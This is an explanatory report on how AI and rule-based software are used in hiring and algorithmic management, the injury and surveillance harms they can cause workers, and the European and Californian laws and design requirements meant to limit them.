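# Designing AI for human-resource decisions so that it does not threaten workers' life, freedom or dignity

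## How AI enters decisions about applicants and workers

Employers have kept staff records on computers for decades. They now also use software to rank job applicants, assign shifts, measure output, set pay, and single out workers for warnings or dismissal. A human-resources (HR) decision system is software whose scores, rankings, classifications or recommendations an employer uses to make or support a decision about an applicant or worker. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence and others only apply fixed rules, but either kind can do serious harm. Software can set a warehouse pace that injures people, record every message an employee sends, or reject an applicant who never finds out why. Designers need to work out which properties of the software, and of the procedure around it, would prevent such harm.

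### From job description to dismissal

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. In late 2025, they interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States about their use of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text on request).

AI enters hiring at the very start, when a recruiter records a conversation with the hiring manager about a vacancy. A language model turns the recording into a job description, interview questions and a rubric for marking the answers. One director of recruitment who works this way told researchers that "we don't have to do too much beyond that". The rubric, a product of seemingly clerical work, determines what will count as a good applicant before anyone has applied.

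Sourcing means finding people by advertising or by approaching them. *Employment*, European Commission guidance on the AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), gives examples that include a tool that searches social media and agency databases for matching profiles and a tool that picks which users see a job advertisement. People who are not shown the advertisement may never learn that the vacancy exists.

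During screening, software compares each application with the job description or with data on earlier hires, and returns a score, a ranking or a label such as "high fit". An automated background check can combine official records, employment gaps and online activity into a risk score. Some interview systems score spoken or written answers and rank the applicants. Others only transcribe the conversation and summarise it for the hiring manager. The transcript remains available, but one recruiter told Surati and colleagues that people very rarely go back to it. The hiring manager then decides who gets an offer, often using a file that software has largely written.

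After hiring, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or discipline work is usually called algorithmic management. In one of the European Commission's examples, a scheduler for a shop or warehouse ranks workers for every shift by punctuality, customer ratings and how often they accept the shifts on offer. Low-ranked workers may get fewer and less predictable hours. Monitoring tools log working time, speed and location, and sometimes the tone of calls or signs of fatigue. Evaluation tools turn these records into targets, leaderboards, bonuses and sanctions. Workers can also lose their work without a manager's involvement or a dismissal letter. In another of the Commission's examples, a tutoring platform suspends a tutor's account for a month when the performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row, and closes the account permanently if low ratings persist.

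### Filters, scoring models and language models

A rule-based filter applies a rule that somebody wrote down, such as rejecting anyone who has no driving licence or less than three years' experience. Anyone with access to the rule can read and dispute it. When the filter makes a mistake, the fault usually lies in the rule or in the data about the person.

To build a trained scoring model, a developer collects records of past applicants or employees. Each record contains a set of features (education, previous jobs, test answers) and an outcome, such as whether the person got the job or how a manager later rated them. An algorithm then adjusts numerical weights until the score predicts the outcome as well as it can. The weights reflect whatever connects the features with the outcome in those records, including the habits of the managers who made the earlier decisions.

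A large language model learns from a vast body of text and can follow written instructions. A recruiter gives it a résumé, a job description and a request, known as a prompt, and gets back a summary, a set of interview questions or a percentage match. With speech software, the model can also question applicants and respond to their answers. The method is cheap because an employer needs no hiring records to start. But a "78% match" from a chatbot is generated text and need not correspond to any measured chance that the applicant would do well. A differently worded prompt may produce a different number for the same résumé.

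Real products mix these methods. A language model may extract years of experience from a résumé, a scoring model may rank the results, and a fixed rule may cut the list. The mixture matters legally because the AI Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, points out that many algorithmic management tools are not AI. A worker dismissed by a crude rule is no better off than one dismissed by AI, so it makes sense to hold every HR decision system to the same design requirements.

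### One thousand applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. A model scores each one, software ranks them, and a recruiter receives the top 50. At five minutes per application, the recruiter can read those in a little over four hours, whereas reading all 1,000 would take about 83 hours. The employer rejects the other 950 applicants without anyone considering their applications.

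Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 would do the job well, and that 30 of those are in the top 50. This is quite a good prediction, since a random draw of 50 would contain about five. The recruiter can still find and turn down the 20 weak applicants in the top 50, but even a careful recruiter cannot recover the 70 good applicants below the cut. The employer will not discover the loss, because it cannot compare applicants' scores with their performance if they never start the job.

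A designer can change this outcome by changing the data, the target or the threshold. The data are the past records the model learns from and the information it takes in about each applicant. The target is what the score predicts. A model that predicts "a recruiter hired this person" will imitate earlier recruiters, while one that predicts "this person was still here after two years" measures retention and may count against people who left because of illness or bad management. In the example, the threshold comes from the recruiter's working day, and there may be almost no difference between applicant 50 and applicant 51.

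The display might then show the recruiter a bare number, a ranked list, a summary, or the application itself with the score hidden until the recruiter has formed a view. The last step is review, which covers who looks at the output, which cases they look at, and what they can change. If the recruiter also read 50 applications drawn at random from the 950, the sample would contain between three and four good applicants on average (50 × 70/950). This would take another four hours, and most of the 70 good applicants would still go unread, but the employer would learn that the cut is excluding good applicants.

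The random sample also shows how a design requirement differs from a principle. "Respect applicants' dignity" and "keep a human in control" are principles. They state an aim, and even a careless employer can profess them. A design requirement is a property of the system, or of the procedure around it, that someone can test. For example, a requirement might be that in every hiring round a recruiter reads 50 randomly chosen applications from below the cutoff and can move any of them up, and that the system logs each change. An auditor can ask for the log. The requirement may still be a poor one, if 50 is too few or the recruiter skims, but then there is evidence to show this and to support replacing it.

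### Providers and deployers

One organisation seldom makes all of these choices. The AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, here the employer, recruitment agency or platform. An employer that builds a screening model for its own use is both. An employer that buys a high-risk system and puts its own name or trademark on it is also both, because the European Commission's *Article 25* gives it the provider's obligations.

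In the example, the software company would normally pick the data and the target, while the employer would set the threshold and organise the review. Each can then blame the other, the company by arguing that its score was only a recommendation and the employer by arguing that it relied on a professional product. Whoever writes a design requirement therefore has to name the party that must meet it.

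General-purpose chatbots make the division harder to draw. One young recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she asks ChatGPT how closely a résumé matches a job description, as a percentage, and treats the answer as a tip. By writing that prompt, she chooses what to measure and how the result is shown, probably without any of the testing a specialised provider could do.

### How many employers use such systems

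The best cross-country figures come from the OECD, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It asked whether their firms had adopted any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

| Share of managers whose firms have such tools | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
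| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also use more of these tools at once, with over three-quarters of US managers reporting ten or more of the 15. The gap is widest for the more intrusive tools. In the US, 55% of firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.

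The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it had a single tool, even one that only collects data. A study by the research agency Visionary Analytics for the European Commission used a narrower measure and found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. Tools that sanction poor performance are rarer still, at 14% across the six OECD countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. None of the 15 uses concerns hiring. Surati and colleagues sought out recruiters who already used generative AI, so their interviews are evidence of how recruiters use it but provide little evidence of how many do.

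About 60% of the managers in the OECD survey thought the software improved their own decisions. Yet nearly two-thirds of those using it had at least one worry about its effect on workers, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that they could not follow the software's logic (27%), or that it did not adequately protect workers' health (27%). The OECD did not ask workers these questions.

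### The legal setting in Europe

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in employment. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, this category covers systems for recruitment and selection, promotion and termination, allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. It also applies to systems used on freelancers and platform workers. Some narrow tools, such as interview schedulers, can be exempt.

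Legislators postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose common name is the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. From then on, providers will have to identify and reduce risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, build in record-keeping, write instructions for deployers, make human oversight possible, and reach adequate levels of accuracy, robustness and security. Deployers have a list of their own in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must:

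- use the system as the provider's instructions prescribe;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it;
- make sure that the input data is relevant and representative, so far as they control it;
- monitor the system, and report it and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
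- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Under the official text, the AI Act's duty to inform workers does not bind employers until December 2027, because it sits in the part of the Act that the Omnibus moved to that date. Law firms have given employers conflicting advice on this. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reads the text the same way, but Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources in the EU* (2026) told clients in February that the duty already applied, whatever happened to the deadlines. Crowell & Moring were right about national rules on informing and consulting staff, which the AI Act leaves in place. A Belgian collective agreement of 1983 requires employers to consult staff before they introduce technology with significant collective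 consequences for work, and Spain and Portugal require employers to give workers' representatives information about algorithms.

Other obligations already apply. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. The AI Act's prohibitions, including one on most emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. Employers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus removed the obligation to ensure a sufficient level.

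Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. If a system is already on the market by then, the duties begin only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union applies this exemption to the whole product line, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy of a screening model before the deadline can keep selling that model to new employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Providers update HR software often, so how many systems remain exempt will depend largely on which updates the authorities treat as significant.

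## Life and health: when a management system makes work dangerous

An HR decision system threatens life or health when the way it paces, schedules or pressures work can cause death, injury, or physical or mental illness. Examples include a warehouse worker's torn shoulder, a courier's fatal crash or a driver's depression, if the system's targets contributed to it. Losing a job is also a grave harm, but an employer who has wrongly dismissed someone can restore the job and pay the missing wages, neither of which would heal a damaged spine. The two kinds of harm are linked because people often accept a dangerous pace for fear of losing their jobs.

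Safety specialists use the term psychosocial risk for features of working life, such as time pressure, bullying or having no say over one's tasks, that can make people ill. The harm can be physical as well as mental, because people who are rushed and anxious lift badly and drive too fast.

### How a count turns into an injury

Good, productive work is hard to measure, so an employer's software measures an easier proxy, such as units per hour, idle minutes or delivery time. The employer then sets a target for the proxy and penalizes workers who miss it, for example with a warning, fewer shifts or dismissal. Under this threat, workers save time on things the software does not measure. It records every parcel, but not whether a worker bends their knees to lift it or gets a colleague's help with a heavy box, so workers skip these precautions first. The numbers improve, and the employer takes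 this as proof that the pace is reasonable.

The best-documented case is Amazon. The US Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) draws on some of the company's internal studies and on interviews that Senator Bernie Sanders's staff held with 135 people about its warehouses. Workers who seal small packages reported a target of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Another worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, and stretching, machine faults and visits to the toilet all counted against his average. In December 2023, an employee explained 48 minutes of idle time by several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk and issued a written warning for the other 34. Workers also said that nobody could lift the way the company's safety videos showed and still meet the required rate. The interviewees had volunteered, so their accounts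 are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

### A rule that always finds someone

Suppose a warehouse has 100 pickers, who take items from shelves. The slowest picks 201 items an hour, the next 202, and so on up to 300. Every Friday the software warns the slowest 10 per cent, the ten people at 201 to 210. If all 100 become afraid and speed up by 20 items an hour, the slowest ten will pick 221 to 230, and the software will still warn them. Because it compares workers only with one another, the group cannot reduce the number of warnings by working faster.

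The same thing happens if everyone is equally good. If only luck separated the pickers' weekly figures, each would have a 10 per cent chance of a warning every week and about a 0.4 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 52) of getting through a year without one.

The warning cutoff also rises over time. In a simplified example using the original speeds, warned workers leave at once and the employer hires ten replacements with speeds of 205, 215 and so on up to 295. In the second week the software warns everyone at 218 or below, and by the third week the cutoff has reached 225. A picker who works at a steady 215 is safe in the first week but gets a warning in the second without having slowed down.

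Amazon told the committee that it compares workers each week with others doing the same job at the same site, that the slowest 5 per cent may face discipline, and that it rarely dismisses anyone this way. Internal documents from 2020 add a second condition, that the worker also had to be below half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether this condition still applies. If it does, and the expected rate in the example is 250, the software would warn nobody, because a worker would have to be below 125.

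In its reply to the report, Amazon defended relative expectations by saying they reflect "what the team at a site is actually accomplishing in any given week". That is evidence that most people can keep up the pace for a week, but not that they can do so for years without injury. If fear has already made everyone work faster, the expectation will have risen too.

### Injuries in warehouses

US employers report workplace injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of these records by the Strategic Organizing Center, a group of trade unions, counts an injury as serious if it keeps someone off work or leaves them at work but unable to do their normal job. Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 in other companies' warehouses. This gap alone cannot prove that the pace of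 work is the cause, because warehouses also differ in their goods, equipment and record-keeping. Injuries also rose from 770 to 1,032 in the week of Amazon's Prime Day sale, but people work longer hours during a sale, so some of the rise would have happened even if each hour had been as safe as before.

Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses with others that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own are that large. But the Strategic Organizing Center pointed out that Amazon employs 79 per cent of the people in that category, so the comparison is largely with Amazon's own warehouses.

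Amazon and the unions also disagree about how much injuries have fallen. In its safety figures for 2025, Amazon reported that recordable injuries (those needing more than first aid) had fallen by 39 per cent in its US warehouses over six years, and lost-time injuries by 79 per cent. The unions found that injuries fell by only about 10 per cent across Amazon's US operations between 2020 and 2024. Part of the difference comes from the starting year, because injuries had already fallen sharply in early 2020. The type of injury counted also matters. Between 2020 and 2024, lost-time cases fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers, but light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5, so lost-time cases alone make the improvement look larger than it was.

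Robots seem to produce a similar shift. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), which summarises research by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, reports that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work than its traditional ones, but 77 per cent more sprains, strains and other lesser injuries. The robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks, but workers wrote online that in some cases they then had to pick two to three times as fast. Because the robots and the faster pace arrived together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Amazon's own published data for 2022 show lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries at its robotic sites.

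Amazon's own researchers came closer to testing whether disciplining people for slowness causes injuries. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the company stopped this discipline, and injury rates fell to 40 per cent below the 2019 level. An internal team called Project Soteria analysed data on about 423,000 employees to find out why. It concluded that the pause had contributed to the fall, and that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working too slowly. But the unlimited unpaid leave that Amazon introduced that spring may also have reduced injuries, and some workers may have slowed down because they were already in pain, received a warning and only then reported the injury.

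A second internal team, Core AI, found instead that people who worked faster had fewer injuries, and suggested that slower workers were frailer. But Core AI had no data on workers' targets and could not follow anyone over time, so it too could have mistaken people slowed by injury for people who were already slow, as its report acknowledged.

A third study, Project Elderwand, looked at how many items a person can pick before the strain on the lower back becomes excessive. It set an upper limit of 1,940 items per ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398, and estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19 per cent. Amazon says it tried enforced breaks and they did not work. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the trial was designed to measure disruption to operations and was too small to detect an effect on injuries, in which case its result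 is not evidence against the limit.

Amazon has had more success in legal proceedings. A judge in Washington state ruled that regulators had not shown the company's pace of work to be hazardous, and OSHA later withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations in a settlement, according to Amazon. The company also argues that its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. That is a fair reply to the claim that fast delivery itself causes injuries, but delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast packers have to work, since a parcel can arrive sooner because it started from a nearer warehouse. Together, the studies provide good evidence that more repetition means more strain injuries. An added effect from discipline is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

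### Riders and crashes

Delivery riders may run red lights to save time. *Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents* links this to pay per delivery and to ratings that give fast riders more orders. Yet 88 per cent of the riders in the study wore helmets, which, unlike stopping at a light, do not slow them down. This suggests that the riders were not simply reckless.

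Crashes are common among food delivery riders. *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), estimates that 25 per cent of riders have had a road accident. Individual surveys vary widely, and *A decision tree model for traffic accident prediction among food delivery riders* reports 45.1 per cent in Thailand. These figures show that riding for a living is dangerous, but not how much of the danger comes from the app. A platform could test this by relaxing its deadlines in some randomly chosen districts and comparing crashes per kilometre there with those in other districts.

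### Stress, pain and sleep

In *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden. Severe psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among workers managed most closely by software as among those with little or no such management (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 3.02). Accidents that led to sick leave were 1.92 times as common, and frequent muscle or joint pain was 1.54 times as common. The link with poor sleep was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, income and other differences. Only 84 people were in the most closely managed group, and the researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram, where workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

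Effects were smaller in a much larger random sample. Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026), in *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, analysed 2022 responses from 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. They looked at three functions: monitoring, automatic allocation of work, and performance ratings. Each additional function was associated with 6 to 11 per cent higher odds of problems such as fatigue, anxiety and pain. Only monitoring was linked to all five problems they studied. The association with accidents was clear only in Greece and Sweden.

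Müller and colleagues adjusted for time pressure and other known causes of stress, so they may have understated the harm. If software makes people ill by rushing them, adjusting for time pressure removes that part of the effect. But people answered each survey only once, so the results cannot rule out that employers install more monitoring in jobs that were already stressful.

### Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive

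The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, already addresses such dangers in companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. Article 12 requires these companies to assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks. They must then check whether their safeguards suit those risks, introduce preventive measures, and consult workers or their representatives. The article also bans platforms from using these systems in any way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their physical or mental health, so a risk assessment does not excuse a dangerous deadline.

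Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed, but Article 12 covers only people who have an employment relationship or are legally treated as having one. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, Wray (2026) wants states to extend Article 12 to everyone who works through a platform. This makes sense, because a crash does the same damage whatever the worker's contract. Conventional warehouses and haulage firms are covered by older safety law rather than the directive, but a designer can apply the same standard to them. The directive does not define undue pressure, so an auditor needs something more definite to check.

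### Four requirements

Many systems use an optimiser, a program that searches for the schedule or allocation with the highest output or lowest cost. If it counts each expected injury as a $50,000 cost, it will choose a faster pace on a busy day when doing so brings in $60,000 of extra orders per expected injury. To prevent this, the provider should build in a hard limit on workload that the optimiser cannot exceed, however much money a higher workload would bring in. The deployer should set that limit from ergonomic evidence about the particular job.

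With Elderwand's figure, a picker working at 266 items an hour would reach the limit of 1,940 after about seven hours and 20 minutes, and the software would then have to assign a different task. An auditor can search the logs for shifts above the limit, starting with the week of the biggest sale. For riders, the limit would be a delivery time they can meet at legal speeds in the day's traffic and weather. Penalties should never depend on rank, because someone always ranks last.

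The deployer should exclude toilet visits, drinking water, equipment faults and safety pauses from idle time, and also from the hours used to calculate a worker's speed. Otherwise these breaks will still lower the worker's measured speed. Someone who picks 1,800 items in nine hours averages 200 an hour, but if half an hour of that was rest, the working speed is about 212. Time spent on call, however, should not count as rest. *Occupational Fatigue and Multidimensional Traffic Risk Outcomes Among Motorcycle-Based Food Delivery Workers* notes that a rider's supposed break may be unpaid waiting for the next order. To test both rules, an auditor can feed the software an invented shift with known breaks and see what it records.

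**Injury monitoring.** The deployer should count first-aid cases, light-duty injuries, lost-time injuries and near misses, and divide each count by hours worked. It should also record each person's target and the speed they achieved, and follow the same people over time. This would fill the gaps that weakened Core AI's analysis. Reports of pain must not affect anyone's score, or workers will stop making them.

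Before the system goes live, the deployer and workers' representatives should agree on a stop rule that switches off pace targets and penalties when injuries reach a set level. For example, a site with 1,000 full-time workers might set the threshold at six serious injuries in four weeks. At a rate of 3.0 serious injuries per 100 workers a year, the site would expect about 2.3 in four weeks. If injuries occur independently, it would reach the threshold in roughly 3 per cent of four-week periods, causing a false alarm about once every two and a half years. At 5.9 per 100, it would reach the threshold in about 30 per cent of periods, or about four times a year. Sites of other sizes need other thresholds.

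Amazon's pause on speed warnings in 2020 shows that an employer can suspend penalties quickly. But during the pause, its managers gave out more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. A rule that suspends a penalty should therefore also cover any penalty that could replace it, and the speed targets should return only after someone with authority over them has found and removed the cause of the danger.

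### A camera that watches for tired drivers

A fatigue detector is hard to reconcile with these requirements. A camera in the cab tracks the driver's eyelids and gaze, and an alarm sounds when they suggest sleepiness. This could save the lives of the driver and others, but the camera has to watch the driver's face for the whole shift. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from processing data on a person's psychological state or inferring their health. It does not mention fatigue, and it is unclear whether sleepiness falls under either prohibition.

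A camera that detects fatigue can easily become a disciplinary tool. Vans that deliver for Amazon already carry cameras that detect unsafe driving, though the company does not describe them as fatigue detectors. Drivers receive tips at their next stops, and if the unsafe driving continues, the system notifies the delivery firm that employs them. A driver who expects alarms to reach their employer has a reason to hide tiredness or cover the lens.

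The deployer should check the schedule first. If it keeps people driving until they nod off, a drowsiness detector only shifts the blame onto them. The limit on driving hours therefore has to come before the detector, and the optimiser must not lengthen shifts because a camera can catch drowsiness. An alarm should lead to a paid stop and move every later delivery time back. Otherwise a drowsy driver would lose pay or fall behind by stopping. The camera can analyse images inside the vehicle and delete them at once. The scheduling team needs only the number of alarms per route and shift, with small groups merged so that nobody can pick out one driver. The deployer should also fit the detector to vehicles chosen at random, compare their crashes with those of the other vehicles, and remove it if it does not reduce crashes.

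A driver who ignores repeated alarms at the wheel of a 40-tonne lorry is a harder case, because keeping the alarms entirely private would put other road users at risk. The system could alert the dispatcher that the vehicle must stop, without sharing images or a fatigue score, and the dispatcher could then withhold further work until the driver has rested. The dispatcher will often guess the reason for the alert, but this intrusion on the driver's privacy is justifiable as long as the employer cannot use the alert for discipline or performance scoring. An employer that will not accept this condition should shorten shifts instead of installing the camera.

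## Freedom: monitoring, inference and the power to refuse

A driver who never comes to harm can still object to a fatigue camera on grounds of freedom. Freedom at work covers at least three things, and a system can violate one without violating another, so each needs its own test.

### Three senses of freedom at work

Non-interference means that nobody obstructs, watches or questions people in matters that are theirs to decide. An employer pays for the right to give instructions, but that right largely excludes rest breaks, chats with colleagues, calls to a doctor and evenings at home. To test for interference, an auditor can go through an ordinary working day and note each time the software records the worker at such moments, blocks them or prompts a manager to ask for an explanation.

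Non-domination is more demanding. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) argue that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Their usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time without having to answer for it.

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied this idea to employers. She defines a government as any arrangement in which some people give others orders backed by penalties, and calls it private when those who take the orders have no standing to hold it to account. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss people for almost any reason, sometimes including what they do off duty. Anderson argues that being able to quit does not make workers free, just as being able to emigrate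 does not make a dictator's subjects free. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying in the same book, thought that competition for staff restrains employers more than she allows. He is probably right about an engineer with three job offers, but much less so about a packer in a town with one big warehouse.

To test for domination, an auditor asks what the worst manager in the firm could do with the system's data. The firm passes only if a rule fixed in advance, and enforced by someone that manager does not control, would prevent it, however decently managers have behaved so far.

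Freedom can also mean being able to act on one's own reasons. Suppose a care worker thinks she should stay five more minutes with a frightened patient, but leaves because her tablet is about to mark the visit as late. Nobody forced her to leave, but the software has replaced her judgment. This kind of interference is harder to observe, but an auditor can ask workers what they avoid doing because it might lower their scores, and then check whether it does.

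An employer can restrict one of these freedoms without restricting another. If nobody knows about a hidden camera or looks at its footage, workers behave as they would have without it. But whoever owns the footage can search it for a pretext when they want to get rid of someone. By contrast, a published ban on using a phone while driving a forklift interferes with drivers but gives nobody arbitrary power over them.

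### From records to guesses

Monitoring records what people do, and inference uses those records to estimate something they have not disclosed. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes how employers can use webcams to assess employees' attention from their body movements and facial expressions, and can also track body temperature, sweat and bathroom visits. Such data can support guesses about mood, illness or pregnancy.

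To guess which workers will resign, a developer takes the records of people who left, finds what changed in the weeks before they left (such as fewer messages or more single days off), and trains a model to look for the same pattern in current staff. A model trained the same way on different examples would produce a score for union sympathy.

Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 employees intend to leave. A model identifies 40 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the other 950. The manager then has a list of 135 people, of whom 95, or about 70 per cent, do not intend to leave. If the manager stops offering training to everyone on the list, those 95 lose it because of a mistaken prediction. A more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer people, but the employer would still be penalising the other 40 for a lawful plan they had kept to themselves. When a model predicts union sympathy, greater accuracy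 makes the problem worse.

People also change their behaviour because someone may be watching. Many American firms monitor messages, and a worker at one of them who wants to ask a colleague about unpaid overtime has to consider how the message would look to a manager, even if no manager ever opens it. Inference widens this effect, because workers who do not know which behaviour feeds a score have a reason to avoid anything unusual. It is difficult to measure how often this happens, since logs do not record the messages people decide not to send.

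### Consent when refusal can cost the job

Workers' agreement to monitoring does not show that they accept it, because they may agree out of fear for their jobs. Suppose a worker would give up €200 to avoid having her location tracked, and losing her job would cost her €6,000. If she thinks that refusing raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, refusing has an expected cost of €300. That is more than the €200 she would give up to avoid tracking, so she signs. This can happen even if the employer never threatens her and does not intend to dismiss anyone who refuses.

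If most workers accept tracking, a manager may also suspect that those who refuse have something to hide, so workers with nothing to hide agree in order to avoid suspicion. Job applicants have even less bargaining power. Some drop out of AI interviews, but they lose their chance at the job by doing so.

In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority stressed that their subordinate position made employees vulnerable. Since that position also weakens their consent, the law has to settle some questions in advance.

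### The European ban on emotion recognition

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the risk of discrimination and intrusion, as well as doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban on emotion recognition at work to applicants as well as workers, whatever their contract. A call centre may not track its employees' anger by webcam or voice, but it may track its customers', for instance to help staff cope with angry callers. It may also use emotion recognition to train staff, as long as the results never reach the HR department or affect anyone's assessment.

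The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. It covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud, and it does not permit general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression. An employer could measure the stress of someone operating a dangerous machine if high stress created a specific danger, but could not use the readings to judge that person's performance. Fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban does not apply to cameras that detect tired drivers.

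The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or typing rhythm, which leaves a large gap. An employer may not use a clerk's typing rhythm to infer that she is angry, but the ban does not cover inferring it from the words she types, although data protection law still applies.

It is also uncertain whether the ban covers intentions, because its text mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face in video calls that he intends to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as including intentions, but the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts.

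### Platform workers and their private channels

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further for platform workers, including the self-employed, and it protects them from the start of recruitment. Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated systems to:

- process data on emotional or psychological state, from whatever source;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers and with representatives;
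- collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights such as joining a union or bargaining collectively;
- infer traits such as ethnic origin, religion, disability, health or union membership;
- identify a person by searching a database of faces or other biometric data.

The article does not mention plans to resign, but a worker could argue that predicting resignations is also illegal, because the article's list of fundamental rights is open-ended and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation. A platform that breaks these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, the highest limit in the EU's privacy law.

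Couriers rarely share a workplace where they can compare their pay. Article 20 therefore requires platforms to give workers a private and secure way to contact each other and their representatives, and forbids platforms from accessing or monitoring those contacts. The platform may run the channel on its own servers, so workers have to trust that it is not monitoring them. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, would remove much of that doubt. It would not hide who wrote to whom, so the platform should not keep records of that.

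The directive also limits arbitrary power directly. If a courier presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform must prove that it had other grounds.

### California's AB 1883

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, a law on workplace surveillance, and SB 947, which deals with discipline and dismissal by software. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). Neural data are measurements of nervous system activity, such as brain waves read by a headband. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), a sponsor of AB 1883, reported that Newsom also signed a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

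AB 1883 began as a much broader bill. The May 2026 version (California State Assembly, *AB 1883*, 2026) would also have prohibited employers from inferring that workers were engaging in legally protected activity, such as union organising, and from drawing conclusions from the way someone walks. Legislators dropped both prohibitions. They also removed workers' right to sue, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. Enforcement now rests with the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

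The penalty is at most $500 per violation, but the law does not define a violation. An employer that scans the faces of 1,000 employees could owe up to $500,000 if each employee counts as a violation, or only $500 if the whole system counts as one.

The law defines surveillance tools to include systems that collect communications, so it appears to cover the emotional analysis of emails, which the European ban leaves out. But its safety clause is badly drafted. It allows employers to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if the tool does nothing the law forbids. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever the purpose is safety, while a union could reply that the condition applies to safety tools too.

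| | AI Act's emotion ban | Platform Work Directive | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Workers and applicants | Platform workers and applicants | Employees |
| Emotion inferred from face or voice | Banned | Banned | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Emotion inferred from written messages | Outside the ban | Banned | Apparently banned if the tool uses AI |
| Predicting union activity | Outside the ban | Banned | Outside the law |
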